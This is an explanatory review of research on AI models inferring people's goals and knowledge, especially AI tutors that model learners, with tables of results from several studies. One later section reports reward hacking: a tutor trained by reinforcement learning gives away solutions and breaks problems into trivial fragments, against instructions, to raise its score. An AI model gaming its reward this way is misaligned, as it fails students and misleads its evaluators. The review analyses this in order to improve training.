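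Without the entropy term, the reward would be just the first sum, and a 100/0 split would score highest, at −0.80. The model would learn to put all its probability on the leading hypothesis after a single step. A helper relying on the model would then fetch the teapot, even though there is a one-in-four chance that the person wants juice.

The formula works only if the hypotheses on the list are different from each other, so anyone who trains with this reward has to rule out repeats. A model that listed tea twice, at 50% each, would get a reward of −0.11, because the entropy term would count the repetition as uncertainty.

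### Helping in a simulated household

Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero in simulated apartments, where a person (also simulated) sets a table, prepares food, or loads a dishwasher or fridge. A helper watches, infers the goal, and fetches things that the person is likely to need. The measure is the speed-up:

speed-up = (time alone / time with help) − 1

A speed-up of 19.1% means that a task that takes 100 steps alone takes about 84 with help. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and for versions trained with one part of the method removed.

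| Version of Qwen3-4B | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.3% |
| Trained with the full method | 19.1% |
| Trained without the prior | 17.0% |
| Trained to give only one hypothesis | 10.3% |
| Trained without the entropy term | 5.2% |

Removing the entropy term hurt performance the most, as expected from the kitchen example. The prior matters less, but it discourages the model from proposing overly broad goals. For example, a model could propose that the person wants to move every item in the apartment. Almost any action would fit that goal, so the action likelihood would be high. The prior penalizes this hypothesis because people rarely want that.

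In the household tasks, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, estimated the likelihoods and priors during training. When that model inferred goals itself, the speed-up was only 12.3%, so the small model did better than the one that had scored it. The larger model could still provide useful scores because it is probably easier to judge how well a given goal fits someone's actions than to infer the right goal while they are still acting. The small model had also been trained on 20 episodes with the same kind of simulated person, and the larger one had not.

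The method doesn't work for every small model. Llama-3.2-3B couldn't write its hypotheses in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on another model's outputs. Its final speed-up was just 4.3%. They suspect it memorised those rather poor examples.

In a simpler grid world, where the person puts two coloured objects next to each other, trained models reached speed-ups of 23.0% and 24.5%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash produced no speed-up, because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of training, because only MindZero's instructions included the rule that the person always goes to the nearer object first.

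Twelve students at Johns Hopkins University then took the place of the simulated person and completed four household tasks on a computer. The speed-up was 19.7% with MindZero, 2.6% with the untrained Qwen3-4B and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash. The trained model did better than the untrained one on all four tasks. The untrained model slowed people down on two of them, in one case by 18.5%, so a helper that infers someone's goal poorly can be worse than no helper.

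Zhang and colleagues report no significant difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash (p = 0.24) and call their performance comparable. But their standard errors match the spread across the four task averages, so the comparison rests on four numbers for each system. A test that small would miss quite a large difference. The result is still useful, since a 4-billion-parameter model can run on a home device. The result is also better for the person, at least in time saved.

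### The reward needs a model of how people act

MindZero trains without labels for mental states, but it needs an estimate of how likely people are to act in a certain way given what they want. If this estimate is wrong, the model learns the error. Suppose the evaluator in the kitchen example is built on the assumption that juice drinkers walk almost straight to the fridge and step left only 5% of the time, when the real figure is 30%. The product for juice falls from 0.15 to 0.025, and the highest reward now goes to a model that assigns 95% to tea. The right answer is still 75%, so the model would learn to be overconfident about people who wander.

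In the simulated apartments this is a minor problem, because the simulated person is a planning program that pursues its goal fairly efficiently. The students' results suggest that the method also tolerates some irregularity in human behavior, but the students were completing assigned tasks. Outside such a study, people pursue several goals at once, change their minds halfway, or act without a clear goal. Binz and colleagues also found that post-training makes language models worse at predicting human choices, which is a concern because the evaluator might be an assistant model. If its predictions assume people are more rational than they are, training with MindZero's reward will pass on that assumption.

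A model also can't use actions to distinguish mental states that lead to the same behaviour. Someone who wants tea and someone who wants hot water for a hot-water bottle both walk to the kettle. Until their behaviour diverges, only the prior distinguishes them, so the model's answer will reflect what the evaluator finds plausible. Zhang and colleagues limited this problem by telling the model which five types of household task were possible. Most of their tests were about goals. Only one set, of two-choice household questions, tested beliefs, and training raised Qwen3-4B's overall score on it from 42.8% to 72.7%.

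### Learning from what users write next

A chatbot can get evidence of what its users want from how they respond. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, about 27% of users' messages were further attempts at the same request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail. A message like this is evidence that the previous answer missed what the person wanted.

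Jin and colleagues turned these messages into training data for Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. In the first, Llama rewrites the unsatisfactory answer using the feedback, and they train it to favour the rewrite over the original. The second covers requests without feedback. A language model summarises each user's past conversations in a short text called a persona, an explicit user model that might record that the user likes statistics and concrete evidence. Llama writes 64 answers to a request, a separate reward model scores them using the persona, and the researchers train Llama to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

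OpenAI's o3 then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones by predicting how each user would rate them. The table shows how often o3 chose the model's answer over ChatGPT's.

| Model | Overall | Personalisation only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 32.5% | 38.2% |
| Trained with rewards that ignore the user | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| Trained with rewards based on the persona | 51.3% | 61.0% |
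| Trained on rewrites from users' feedback | 52.0% | 54.6% |

Training that ignored who the user was (second row) gained 15.4 points overall, compared with 18.8 for persona-based training. Knowledge of the user made a larger difference to personalisation, where it added 8.3 points. This information therefore helped, but most of the overall improvement came from answers that almost anyone would have preferred.

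Ten people also compared answers and preferred those of the two trained models to the untrained Llama's in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. However, they were judging excerpts from other people's conversations, and the original users never rated the new answers. The trained models' answers may therefore not have served those users better.

Training on conversations with 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten people, but filtering out poor rewrites mattered even more. It raised the gain on the user-based evaluation from 2.5 points to 23.4. Some feedback was harmful or contradicted what the user had asked for earlier. The existing reward model that scored answers also helped select which feedback to keep, so the system was learning partly from users and partly from that model's scores.

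### Asking users what they were thinking

What people write next reveals only some of what they thought. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 language models about tasks of their own choosing. As they chatted, they privately noted why they sent each message and how they reacted to each answer, producing 10,174 recorded thoughts. One user asked for help preparing for a trip and received a standard checklist. The user, an anxious, inexperienced traveller going to a conference, found the list generic, but in the next message only asked for a more structured breakdown.

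Self-reports can serve as labels for mental states, so Cuzzolin's argument that such labels are unavailable in realistic settings is a little too strong. But these labels are imperfect, because people report only what they notice and are willing to write down, and writing it down may change what they think.

Frontier models from early 2026 were not good at inferring these thoughts from the conversation. A language model rated inferences by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 from 1 to 5 for similarity to what the user had written, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The average was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, even though for reactions the models could also see the user's next message if there was one. Many different thoughts can fit the same conversation, so some of the error may be impossible to remove without asking the user.

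The recorded thoughts did help the same models predict what users would write next. The predictions scored 21.6 out of 100 for similarity to the real message without the thoughts, and 30.6 with them. This supports the basic idea behind MindZero that mental states help to explain behaviour, but it also shows why MindZero's reward would be harder to use in conversation. Even with the person's own account of their thoughts, the models could not predict most of the next message, so estimates of how likely someone is to write a message given a particular thought could be quite unreliable. The reward only requires comparing hypotheses, which may be easier than predicting the message itself, but these experiments did not test that.

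Jin and colleagues also used the thoughts for training. They found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the recorded reactions but only 450 in the messages, which suggests users often keep their complaints to themselves. They had Qwen3.5-4B revise the answers that people disliked and trained it to prefer the revisions. On Arena-Hard, a general test of following instructions, the model's win rate rose from 22.5% to 43.6% with revisions based on messages and to 48.1% with revisions based on thoughts. The extra 4.5 points may come from the richer content of the thoughts or from having more than twice as many examples. Arena-Hard doesn't involve the people who took part, so it doesn't measure whether the trained model understood any of them better.

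## Can AI tutors work out what a learner knows and act on it?

A student's answers are often clearly right or wrong, so an AI tutor gets better evidence about a person's mind than most chatbots do. It can use this evidence to build a learner model, an estimate of what the student knows, misunderstands and is ready to learn. Tutoring software did this decades before language models, using simple Bayesian arithmetic.

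### Estimating mastery from answers

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994, keeps a probability that a student has mastered a skill and updates it after every answer. Like the kitchen example in the first section, it works backwards from what someone did. It needs four numbers for each skill. For adding fractions, they might be:

- prior mastery, 0.40: the probability that the student had mastered the skill before answering
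- slip, 0.10: the probability that a student who has mastered it gets the answer wrong
- guess, 0.20: the probability that a student who has not mastered it gets the answer right
- learning rate, 0.15: the probability that a student who has not mastered it does so while working on the question

Suppose the student answers correctly. Either they have mastered the skill and did not slip (0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36), or they have not mastered it and guessed (0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12). The probability of mastery is now 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The student may also have learned something from the question, so the last step adds 15% of the remaining 0.25, which gives 0.79. A second correct answer would raise the estimate to 0.95. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen to 0.08, and the learning step would then have raised it to 0.22.

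From the same numbers, the student has a 0.75 probability of getting the next question right (0.79 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.20). Developers can use predictions like this to reward a tutor, as in one of the studies below.

### Why a conversation is harder to score

Knowledge tracing assumes that a student answers a series of separate questions, as Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of tutoring with language models. In a conversation, evidence of what the student knows is scattered through their messages.

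A short exchange in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell what a learner knows. A student had chosen 14 as the value of 7². The tutor explained that the student had to multiply 7 by itself and asked for 7 × 7. The student replied "49", and then "ok" when the tutor checked that this made sense.

A program that counted "49" as a correct answer about squares would raise its estimate from 0.40 to 0.75, as above. But the tutor had already turned the question into a multiplication. If 80% of students who don't understand squares can still work out 7 × 7, the guess probability is 0.80 instead of 0.20, and the correct answer raises the estimate only to 0.43. The right guess probability changes with every hint. Nobody can measure it in advance for every possible hint, and it is even less clear how the program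 should treat a reply of "ok".

Language models can do some of this scoring. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, use a system called LLMKT, which reads the conversation so far, estimates the student's mastery of the skills that the tutor's latest question requires, and predicts whether the student will answer correctly. Given one question that a student answered correctly and one that a student got wrong, LLMKT assigns the first a higher probability of a correct answer about 76% of the time. GPT-3.5 played the students in this dataset, so the figure doesn't measure how well LLMKT predicts children's answers.

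The list of skills can also be wrong. If it doesn't separate squaring from multiplication, "49" is a correct answer to a question about the listed skill. Adak and colleagues warn that the resulting estimates can agree with each other and still be educationally wrong.

### Finding the misconception

A low mastery estimate suggests that a student needs help but not what kind. To work that out, a tutor has to find the misconception, the systematic misunderstanding behind the student's errors. Mitton and colleagues tested whether a model could do this from 922 conversations between students and human tutors. The tutors' diagnoses used 546 different labels, most of them only once. No label in the test set appeared in the training set, so a model couldn't do well by memorising common diagnoses.

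Their system has three stages:

1. Generate: a language model reads the question, the student's answer and the conversation, and writes a short guess at the misconception.
2. Retrieve: a small model that measures similarity of meaning finds the labels closest to this guess.
3. Rerank: a language model reorders these candidates by how well they match the guess.

Splitting the task into stages helped. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received all 546 labels at once, it ranked the right one first less often than a keyword-matching program did. In the three-stage system, Claude's reranking moved the right label up to first place in 73 of 229 cases. The best system overall used a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B, a far smaller model. Fine-tuning taught it, among other things, to write short descriptions in the tutors' style, which are easier to match.

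Many of the system's remaining mistakes sound right. One student thought the gradient of a line was the point where it crosses the vertical axis, but the system's diagnosis was that the student took it to be the horizontal change. Both misconceptions are about gradients, but they call for different explanations. Other mistakes may be harmless. For the student who answered 14, the tutor labelled the error as confusing squaring with doubling, and the system labelled it as multiplying the base by the exponent. Both errors turn 7² into 14, so that answer doesn't show which one the student made. A tutor could ask for 7³, where multiplying by the exponent would give 21. Knowing which question to ask next may matter more than getting the label exactly right.

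The test leaves out some of the hardest cases because Mitton and colleagues kept only conversations in which the tutor thought the misconception was at least 75% likely. The labels are also tutors' opinions, and tutors can misread students.

### The Graph Teaching experiment

A diagnosis helps only if it changes how the tutor teaches. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models choose what to teach, using a puzzle that the same researchers had previously given to people. A learner starts at the top of a diagram of circles joined by lines and moves down, collecting the points in each circle they reach. The learner knows only some of the lines and takes the best route they know. The teacher sees all the lines and points, and the route the learner took, and may reveal one line.

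In an example from the instructions, the learner takes a route worth 4 points. The last circle on the route is worth 1 point, but the circle before it also has a line to one worth 3. A learner who knew about that line would have taken it, so this learner evidently doesn't know about it. Revealing the line raises the score from 4 to 6. Revealing a line from the same circle to one worth 0 would not help.

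The best possible teacher does this reasoning for every set of lines that the learner might know:

value of a line = Σ P(knowledge | route) × (points with the line − points without it)

The sum runs over the learner's possible states of knowledge. The first factor comes from Bayesian inverse planning, and the second is what the learner would gain. Harootonian and colleagues compared this teacher with several simpler strategies. A weaker Bayesian teacher considers which lines the learner must know to have taken the route, but infers nothing from better routes the learner didn't take. Another strategy values each line by the points available along it, regardless of the learner. The main alternative, the reward rule, reveals the line whose two circles are worth the most. In the example, it picks the same line as the best teacher, so one good choice isn't enough to identify a teacher's strategy.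 On other diagrams, the reward rule can choose a line the learner already knows.

Twelve models each worked through 40 puzzles, usually 30 to 40 times. The best possible teacher's strategy predicted most models' choices better than any simpler strategy did. People were more divided. One group inferred what the learner knew, and another relied on rules like the reward rule. A few models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, showed a similar mixture.

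Harootonian and colleagues then gave the models a prompt that makes people better teachers. Before teaching, the teacher has to pick three lines that the learner probably doesn't know. People who practised this way still taught better after the step was removed. The models picked sensible lines but then taught no better overall, and some taught worse. An alternative prompt, to pick the lines connected to the most valuable circles, harmed their teaching more. Many models were already close to the maximum score, which limits how much they could have improved but doesn't explain why some got worse.

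In *SimpleToM*, by contrast, reminding models of their own answer about what a character knew greatly improved their predictions. Perhaps most models were already inferring what the learner knew, so the extra step only made the conversation longer. Either way, a tutor that can list what a student doesn't know will not necessarily use the list.

Harootonian and colleagues caution that a model might have learned a complicated rule that leads to the same choices as the best teacher without representing what the learner knows. Their final test puzzles rule out the simplest such rule, the reward rule, because it does badly on them and most models' choices still fitted the best teacher more closely. Inferring what the learner knows is also unusually straightforward in this puzzle because, according to the instructions, the learner always takes the best route they know, whereas real students slip,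 guess and forget.

### Do tutors respond to a student's errors?

*Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) reports a less favorable result. It tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and GPT-4o on 75 real moments from sessions in which children solved equations with a traditional tutoring program while a parent helped. The models had to suggest messages for the parent to send. For each moment, they received the full record and then five versions that each left out one thing: the child's correct steps, the incorrect steps, the program's suggested next step, its hints, or the skills involved. This produced 1,350 sets of suggestions across the three models. If a tutor adapts to a student's errors, its advice should change when those errors are left out.

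The advice changed significantly in only one of the fifteen comparisons, when the incorrect steps were hidden from Llama3-70B (p = 0.035). About one such result would be expected by chance in fifteen tests at the usual 5% threshold.

The test was also very strict. Borchers and Shou converted the advice into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how much it changed when information was left out. They compared this distance with the distance between randomly paired pieces of advice, most of which came from different children working on different equations. A model therefore counted as sensitive to errors only if leaving them out changed its advice more than switching to another child typically did, so a model could adapt sensibly and still fail. Even so, the distances for the same child were not much smaller than the random ones, which suggests that much of the advice was generic.

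Generic advice can also score well. Borchers and Shou used an automatic classifier to assess whether the models' suggestions followed good tutoring practice, and the smallest model got the highest ratings. Its suggestion for a child stuck on 4*x* − 2 = 6 was to ask what they thought they should do next to solve for *x*. That question is reasonable, but it would suit almost any child and any equation.

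The two experiments measure different things, so their results are compatible. In the puzzle, the learner's route was one of the few things the model was given, and it had to interpret that route to choose well. In the tutoring sessions, the child's errors were one item in a long prompt, and a friendly open question was acceptable whatever the child had done. The age of the models explains only part of the difference, because GPT-4o was tested in both studies. It came closest of the models to human performance in the puzzle, but its advice to parents showed no significant sensitivity to any factor tested. A model may be able to infer what a learner knows and still not do so when the task doesn't require it.

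Each study has a gap that the other's method could fill. Harootonian and colleagues did not test whether the choices got worse when the learner's route was hidden, and Borchers and Shou could not calculate the best message. Borchers and Shou also used models from 2024, so their result is weak evidence of how sensitive current models are. Long conversations may be another problem, since Adak and colleagues cite a study in which tutors that had to match a student's level drifted away from it as the conversation went on.

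### Rewarding tutors for what the student does next

Assistants learn to give good answers, but a tutor that gives the answer leaves the student with nothing to work out. One remedy is to reward the tutor for what the student can do afterwards.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues collected four possible messages for each point in a set of tutoring conversations, one from the human tutor and three from language models. They gave each message a score:

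score = λ × predicted success + (1 − λ) × teaching quality

Predicted success is LLMKT's estimate of the probability that the student's next answer will be right. Teaching quality is GPT-4o's rating of the message against criteria such as accuracy, useful hints and not giving away the answer. The weight λ was 0.5. The researchers then took pairs of messages whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and trained Llama-3.1-8B to favour the higher-scoring message in each pair.

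In one conversation, a student working out a shopkeeper's profit on strawberries, bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 per half dozen, forgot to subtract the cost. The human tutor pointed this out and told the student to try again, which had a predicted success of 0.33. GPT-4o worked out the profit per half dozen and asked the student for the total, which raised the predicted success to 0.59. The trained model asked the student to divide $50 by 2, with a predicted success of 0.84. GPT-4o gave its own message and the trained model's full marks for teaching, so their overall scores would be 0.80 and 0.92.

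Across the test set, average predicted success was 0.65 for the trained model, 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. The trained model's teaching ratings were almost as high as GPT-4o's. Two university students also ranked the messages by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer, and on average they put the trained model first. But their rankings barely agreed (a correlation of 0.06, where 0 means no agreement), so they are very weak evidence.

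The trained model raised predicted success mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. Good tutors often do this, but the reward doesn't distinguish between helping a student and making the question easier. In the knowledge-tracing example, raising the guess probability from 0.20 to 0.80 raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.48 to 0.84, but a correct answer is then very little evidence of mastery. A tutor could use easy questions to keep a student answering correctly for a whole lesson without teaching them much. The teaching criteria partly guard against this, and the researchers suggest that future training reward the student's performance after the conversation.

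Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had already moved closer to that. They trained a tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, in complete conversations with a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B, about maths problems that the student solved between 1% and 60% of the time on its own. After each conversation, the student tried the problem again several times:

reward = share of attempts solved − penalty λ if any judge rejects the conversation

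The judges are language models that check whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it was helpful. Suppose a student succeeds in 90% of attempts after the tutor states the answer, but in only 40% after a conversation with only hints. Without a penalty, training favours stating the answer. With a penalty of λ = 0.75, the reward for stating the answer falls from 0.90 to 0.15, while the reward for hints stays at 0.40, so training favours hints.

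The table shows how often the student improved and how often the tutor gave away the solution, on 500 new problems.

| Tutor | Increase in problems solved (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
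| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash (Google's tutoring model) | 4.3 | 0.9% |

A penalty of λ = 0.5 removes most of the giveaways and reduces improvement by only about five points. Beyond that, the student generally solves fewer problems as the tutor holds back more, but the tutor does better on both measures at λ = 1.25 than at λ = 1.

The left-hand column doesn't measure learning, because the simulated student retries the same problem with the conversation in front of it and the model itself hasn't changed. A child who could solve a problem only with the tutor's messages still on the screen would not have learned much. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would be given later, on different problems. Neither they nor Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues tested their tutors with real students.

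### Making a model get things wrong

Training of this kind is limited by how realistically it simulates the student. The obvious way to simulate a student is to ask a language model to play one, but the model already knows the material that the student is supposed to find difficult. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, call the result competence leakage. On the science section of Brazil's national school exam, the weakest third of real students answered 22% of the questions correctly, while the models playing those students answered 78–83%.

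Developers can instead train a model to make a particular mistake. For *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that solves equations step by step, either correctly or with one of 20 known misconceptions. One is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so 2(3*x* + 4) becomes 6*x* + 4. They taught three small models to solve the equations correctly and then trained them on a single misconception.

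The models picked up the misconception but also began to fail on equations where it doesn't apply, such as those without brackets, which a real student with this misconception can still solve. Adding correct solutions to the training data fixed most of the problem, and one correct example for every four wrong ones was often enough. But models trained on ten misconceptions at once, to represent a tutor's knowledge of many students, stayed good at solving equations. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on many kinds of error helps a model tell right from wrong reasoning.

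The models needed the intermediate steps to do all of this. Models given only wrong final answers reproduced the misconception less than 30% of the time, however many examples they had. Schools mostly record only final answers, which makes this a practical difficulty. The models also needed more than 80 examples of most misconceptions, and a single class is unlikely to supply that many.

### How closely do simulated students match real ones?

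To test this, *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used real maths conversations between middle school students and human tutors. A model reads a conversation up to some point and writes the student's next message, which the researchers compare with what the student wrote. They used seven measures, including wording, the estimated change in the student's knowledge, and how well the message leads into the tutor's real reply. The table shows three others, and its last column covers only messages in which the real student made a mistake.

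| Simulated student | Same kind of message | Both right or both wrong | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to act like a student | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on real conversations | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% |
| The same, trained further on the seven measures | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of how the student behaved | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% |

GPT-4.1's lead over the fine-tuned models in the middle column is misleading, because GPT-4.1 nearly always answers correctly and real students are right more often than not. The model in the last row had an unfair advantage, because it was given a summary of the conversation it had to predict, including the student's errors. It still reproduced fewer than one in five of those errors. Three people with experience of teaching or tutoring maths checked 190 of the messages and found much the same pattern.

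No one could score 100% on these measures, because the same student might write something different on another day, and the researchers don't know the highest achievable score. But 2% and 7% are low enough to matter when using simulated students to train a tutor to correct misconceptions. The simulated students also differed from real ones in style. Real students wrote about four words per message, fine-tuned models about two, and one of the prompted versions about eleven.

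Jiang and colleagues got better results by having a system predict a student's errors than by having models role-play the student. Their system describes the student in the third person, predicts whether and where the student will go wrong on the current question, and then writes a reply that must contain any error it predicted. In one example question, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and back at 15. The correct average speed is 12, but the system predicted that the student it was simulating would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The real student got the question wrong, while the role-playing models all answered 12.

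On two sets of tutoring conversations, the system reproduced 31.5% and 56.5% of real errors, compared with at most 17.2% and 11.0% for role-play. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because here an error counts as reproduced if it belongs to the same categories as the real one. The system also makes errors that the student did not make, and its scores on the second set imply that only about a quarter of its errors matched a real one.

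Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models worse at predicting human choices, but this left open whether an assistant could still describe the mistakes people make. These results suggest that it can, at least in school maths. The third-person wording is probably not the main reason, because most of the advantage disappeared when Jiang and colleagues kept the third-person description but removed the step that predicts the student's state.

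A student's past work also helps models predict what the student will write next. For *Who Am I?*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,775 conversations and 66,705 answers from 670 students. In their system, one model summarises a student's recent history in a readable profile, covering skills, misconceptions and habits such as very short replies, and another uses the profile to write the student's next message. They rewarded the first model when its profile made the student's real messages more probable. The full system chose the same kind of message as the real student 64.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a fine-tuned model without any history.

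### How a tutor can exploit a poor simulation

Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behaviour raises the reward, including behaviour that exploits the simulated student's weaknesses. The clearest example is the tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained without a penalty. It gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations, because the simulated student could get full marks by copying the answer. Tutors trained with a low penalty also used subtler tactics, such as reducing the problem to a fragment like 2 + 3, even when instructed not to.

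The judges caught much of this because the researchers knew what to look for, but other weaknesses would be harder to notice. If the simulated student already knows the maths, almost any hint will lead it to the right answer, and a vague tutor will score as well as a clear one. If its mistakes are random, there is no misconception to find, so training won't reward the tutor for looking for one. The tutor would then learn to ignore the evidence that a learner model depends on, and its scores would not reveal the problem.

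One way to check whether a tutor is exploiting the simulated student it trained with is to test it on a different one. In their main test, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a different judge but the same simulated student. They also tested their tutors on a separate benchmark, where an automatic rater rated the tutor's guidance above a human teacher's 57% of the time after training with λ = 1.25, up from 37% before. The tutor had not trained against that rater, so this improvement can't come from exploiting the student, but it shows only that the messages looked better.

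A simulated student that passed every fidelity test above might still be unreliable for training a tutor. Those tests compare the model's response to a question or message with a real student's response to the same one. A tutor in training tries out messages that no real student has received, so there are no real responses to compare with the simulated ones.

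## Do students learn more when an AI tutor adapts to them?

Several trials now measure what real students learn from AI tutors, and most test whether AI tutoring helps at all. A trial that compares an AI tutor with no tutor can't show whether students learn more because the tutor models them. The tutor might help by explaining clearly, giving quick feedback or keeping students at work, all of which it could do without any information about the individual student.

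Many of the trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. An effect of 0.25 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

### Help with learning and doing the work

A chatbot that can explain a problem can usually solve it too, so a student may use it to finish an exercise without learning much. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 high school maths students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only traditional resources such as textbooks, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

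During practice, students using GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than the group without AI, and those using GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. On a later exam that all students took on their own, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the group without AI. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that its users showed no clear gain over the group without AI either. Large improvements during practice can therefore come with little or no improvement in what students can do alone.

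Unrestricted access to AI doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI, and about 70% of that group did. Everyone then took a short test without AI. The group with access scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher. On a surprise test a week later, its lead was 3.9 points (0.21 SD), just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.068).

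The first result may be too high, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules of the first test. Leaving out those who admitted it reduces the effect to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules of the second test, so its result doesn't have this bias, though it is less precise.

Contractor and Reyes also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and grouped the students by whether the AI had worked with them, done the work for them, or both. The table shows how each group differed from the students without AI, in standard deviations (SD). The students with AI could use it for the first essay but not for the second.

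| What the AI did | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with the student (61% of users) | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both (27%) | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Did the work (9%) | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had the AI write for them handed in by far the best essays but showed no learning gain a week later. We would expect this if delegation replaces learning, but these students were only 9% of the users, probably six or seven people. They also chose to use AI this way, so they may have cared less about the topic to begin with.

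Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer learners towards different uses of the same tool. In four of the six that Contractor and Reyes found, steering learners towards doing their own thinking raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. The other two found no such gain. In Bastani's trial, one of the four, students using GPT Tutor scored 0.18 SD higher than those using GPT Base. A study of Chinese secondary students is consistent with the gains in those four, although it did not assign the uses at random. The students who finished their homework fastest lost most from AI, while AI users who took as long as everyone else scored the same as students without AI.

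The undergraduates used an ordinary chatbot that started with no information about them, so AI tutoring can provide some benefit without an explicit learner model. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average effect of 0.19 SD. A tutor that models the learner therefore has to improve on tools that already work moderately well.

### AI tutors compared with human tutors

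*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Each participant took a 27-question test in quantitative or verbal reasoning. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated educational videos, and took a second test without help. The 13 AI tutors were all general-purpose models with fairly simple instructions.

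Participants with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, which is one or two extra correct answers. They improved by 0.58 points less than those with a human tutor. This small difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of tutor are equally good, because a trial can miss a real difference by chance. Northcutt and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which required the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within 4.09 points of zero. The interval ran from −2.18 to 1.03, so the result passed. The quantitative section also passed on its own, but the verbal section did not, and human tutors had a higher average than AI tutors in all three verbal subjects.

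The 4.09-point margin is wide, since it is two thirds of the AI tutors' advantage over no tutoring. The interval is more informative, and suggests that students who switched from a human to an AI tutor would lose at most about a third of the benefit of tutoring.

The cause of the benefit is less clear. No group spent the hour on practice questions alone, so the trial can't separate the effect of tutoring from the effect of practice. It also can't show how much it helped to give tutors a list of the student's mistakes on the first test, because every tutor, human or AI, received one.

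One result is weak evidence that fitting the lesson to the student matters less than one would expect. Expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, partly on how well they matched the student's mistakes. Some AI tutors that did badly in these comparisons still produced learning gains equivalent to a human tutor's. In the quantitative sessions, faster replies from the tutor correlated with more messages from the student, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. These correlations don't establish cause, and they did not hold in the verbal sessions.

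*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a smaller trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, Eedi offered one of three kinds of help: a hint written in advance for that mistake, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with the LearnLM tutoring model. The table shows how often pupils then succeeded.

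| Help after a mistake | Same question, second attempt | That question or a similar one, eventually | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

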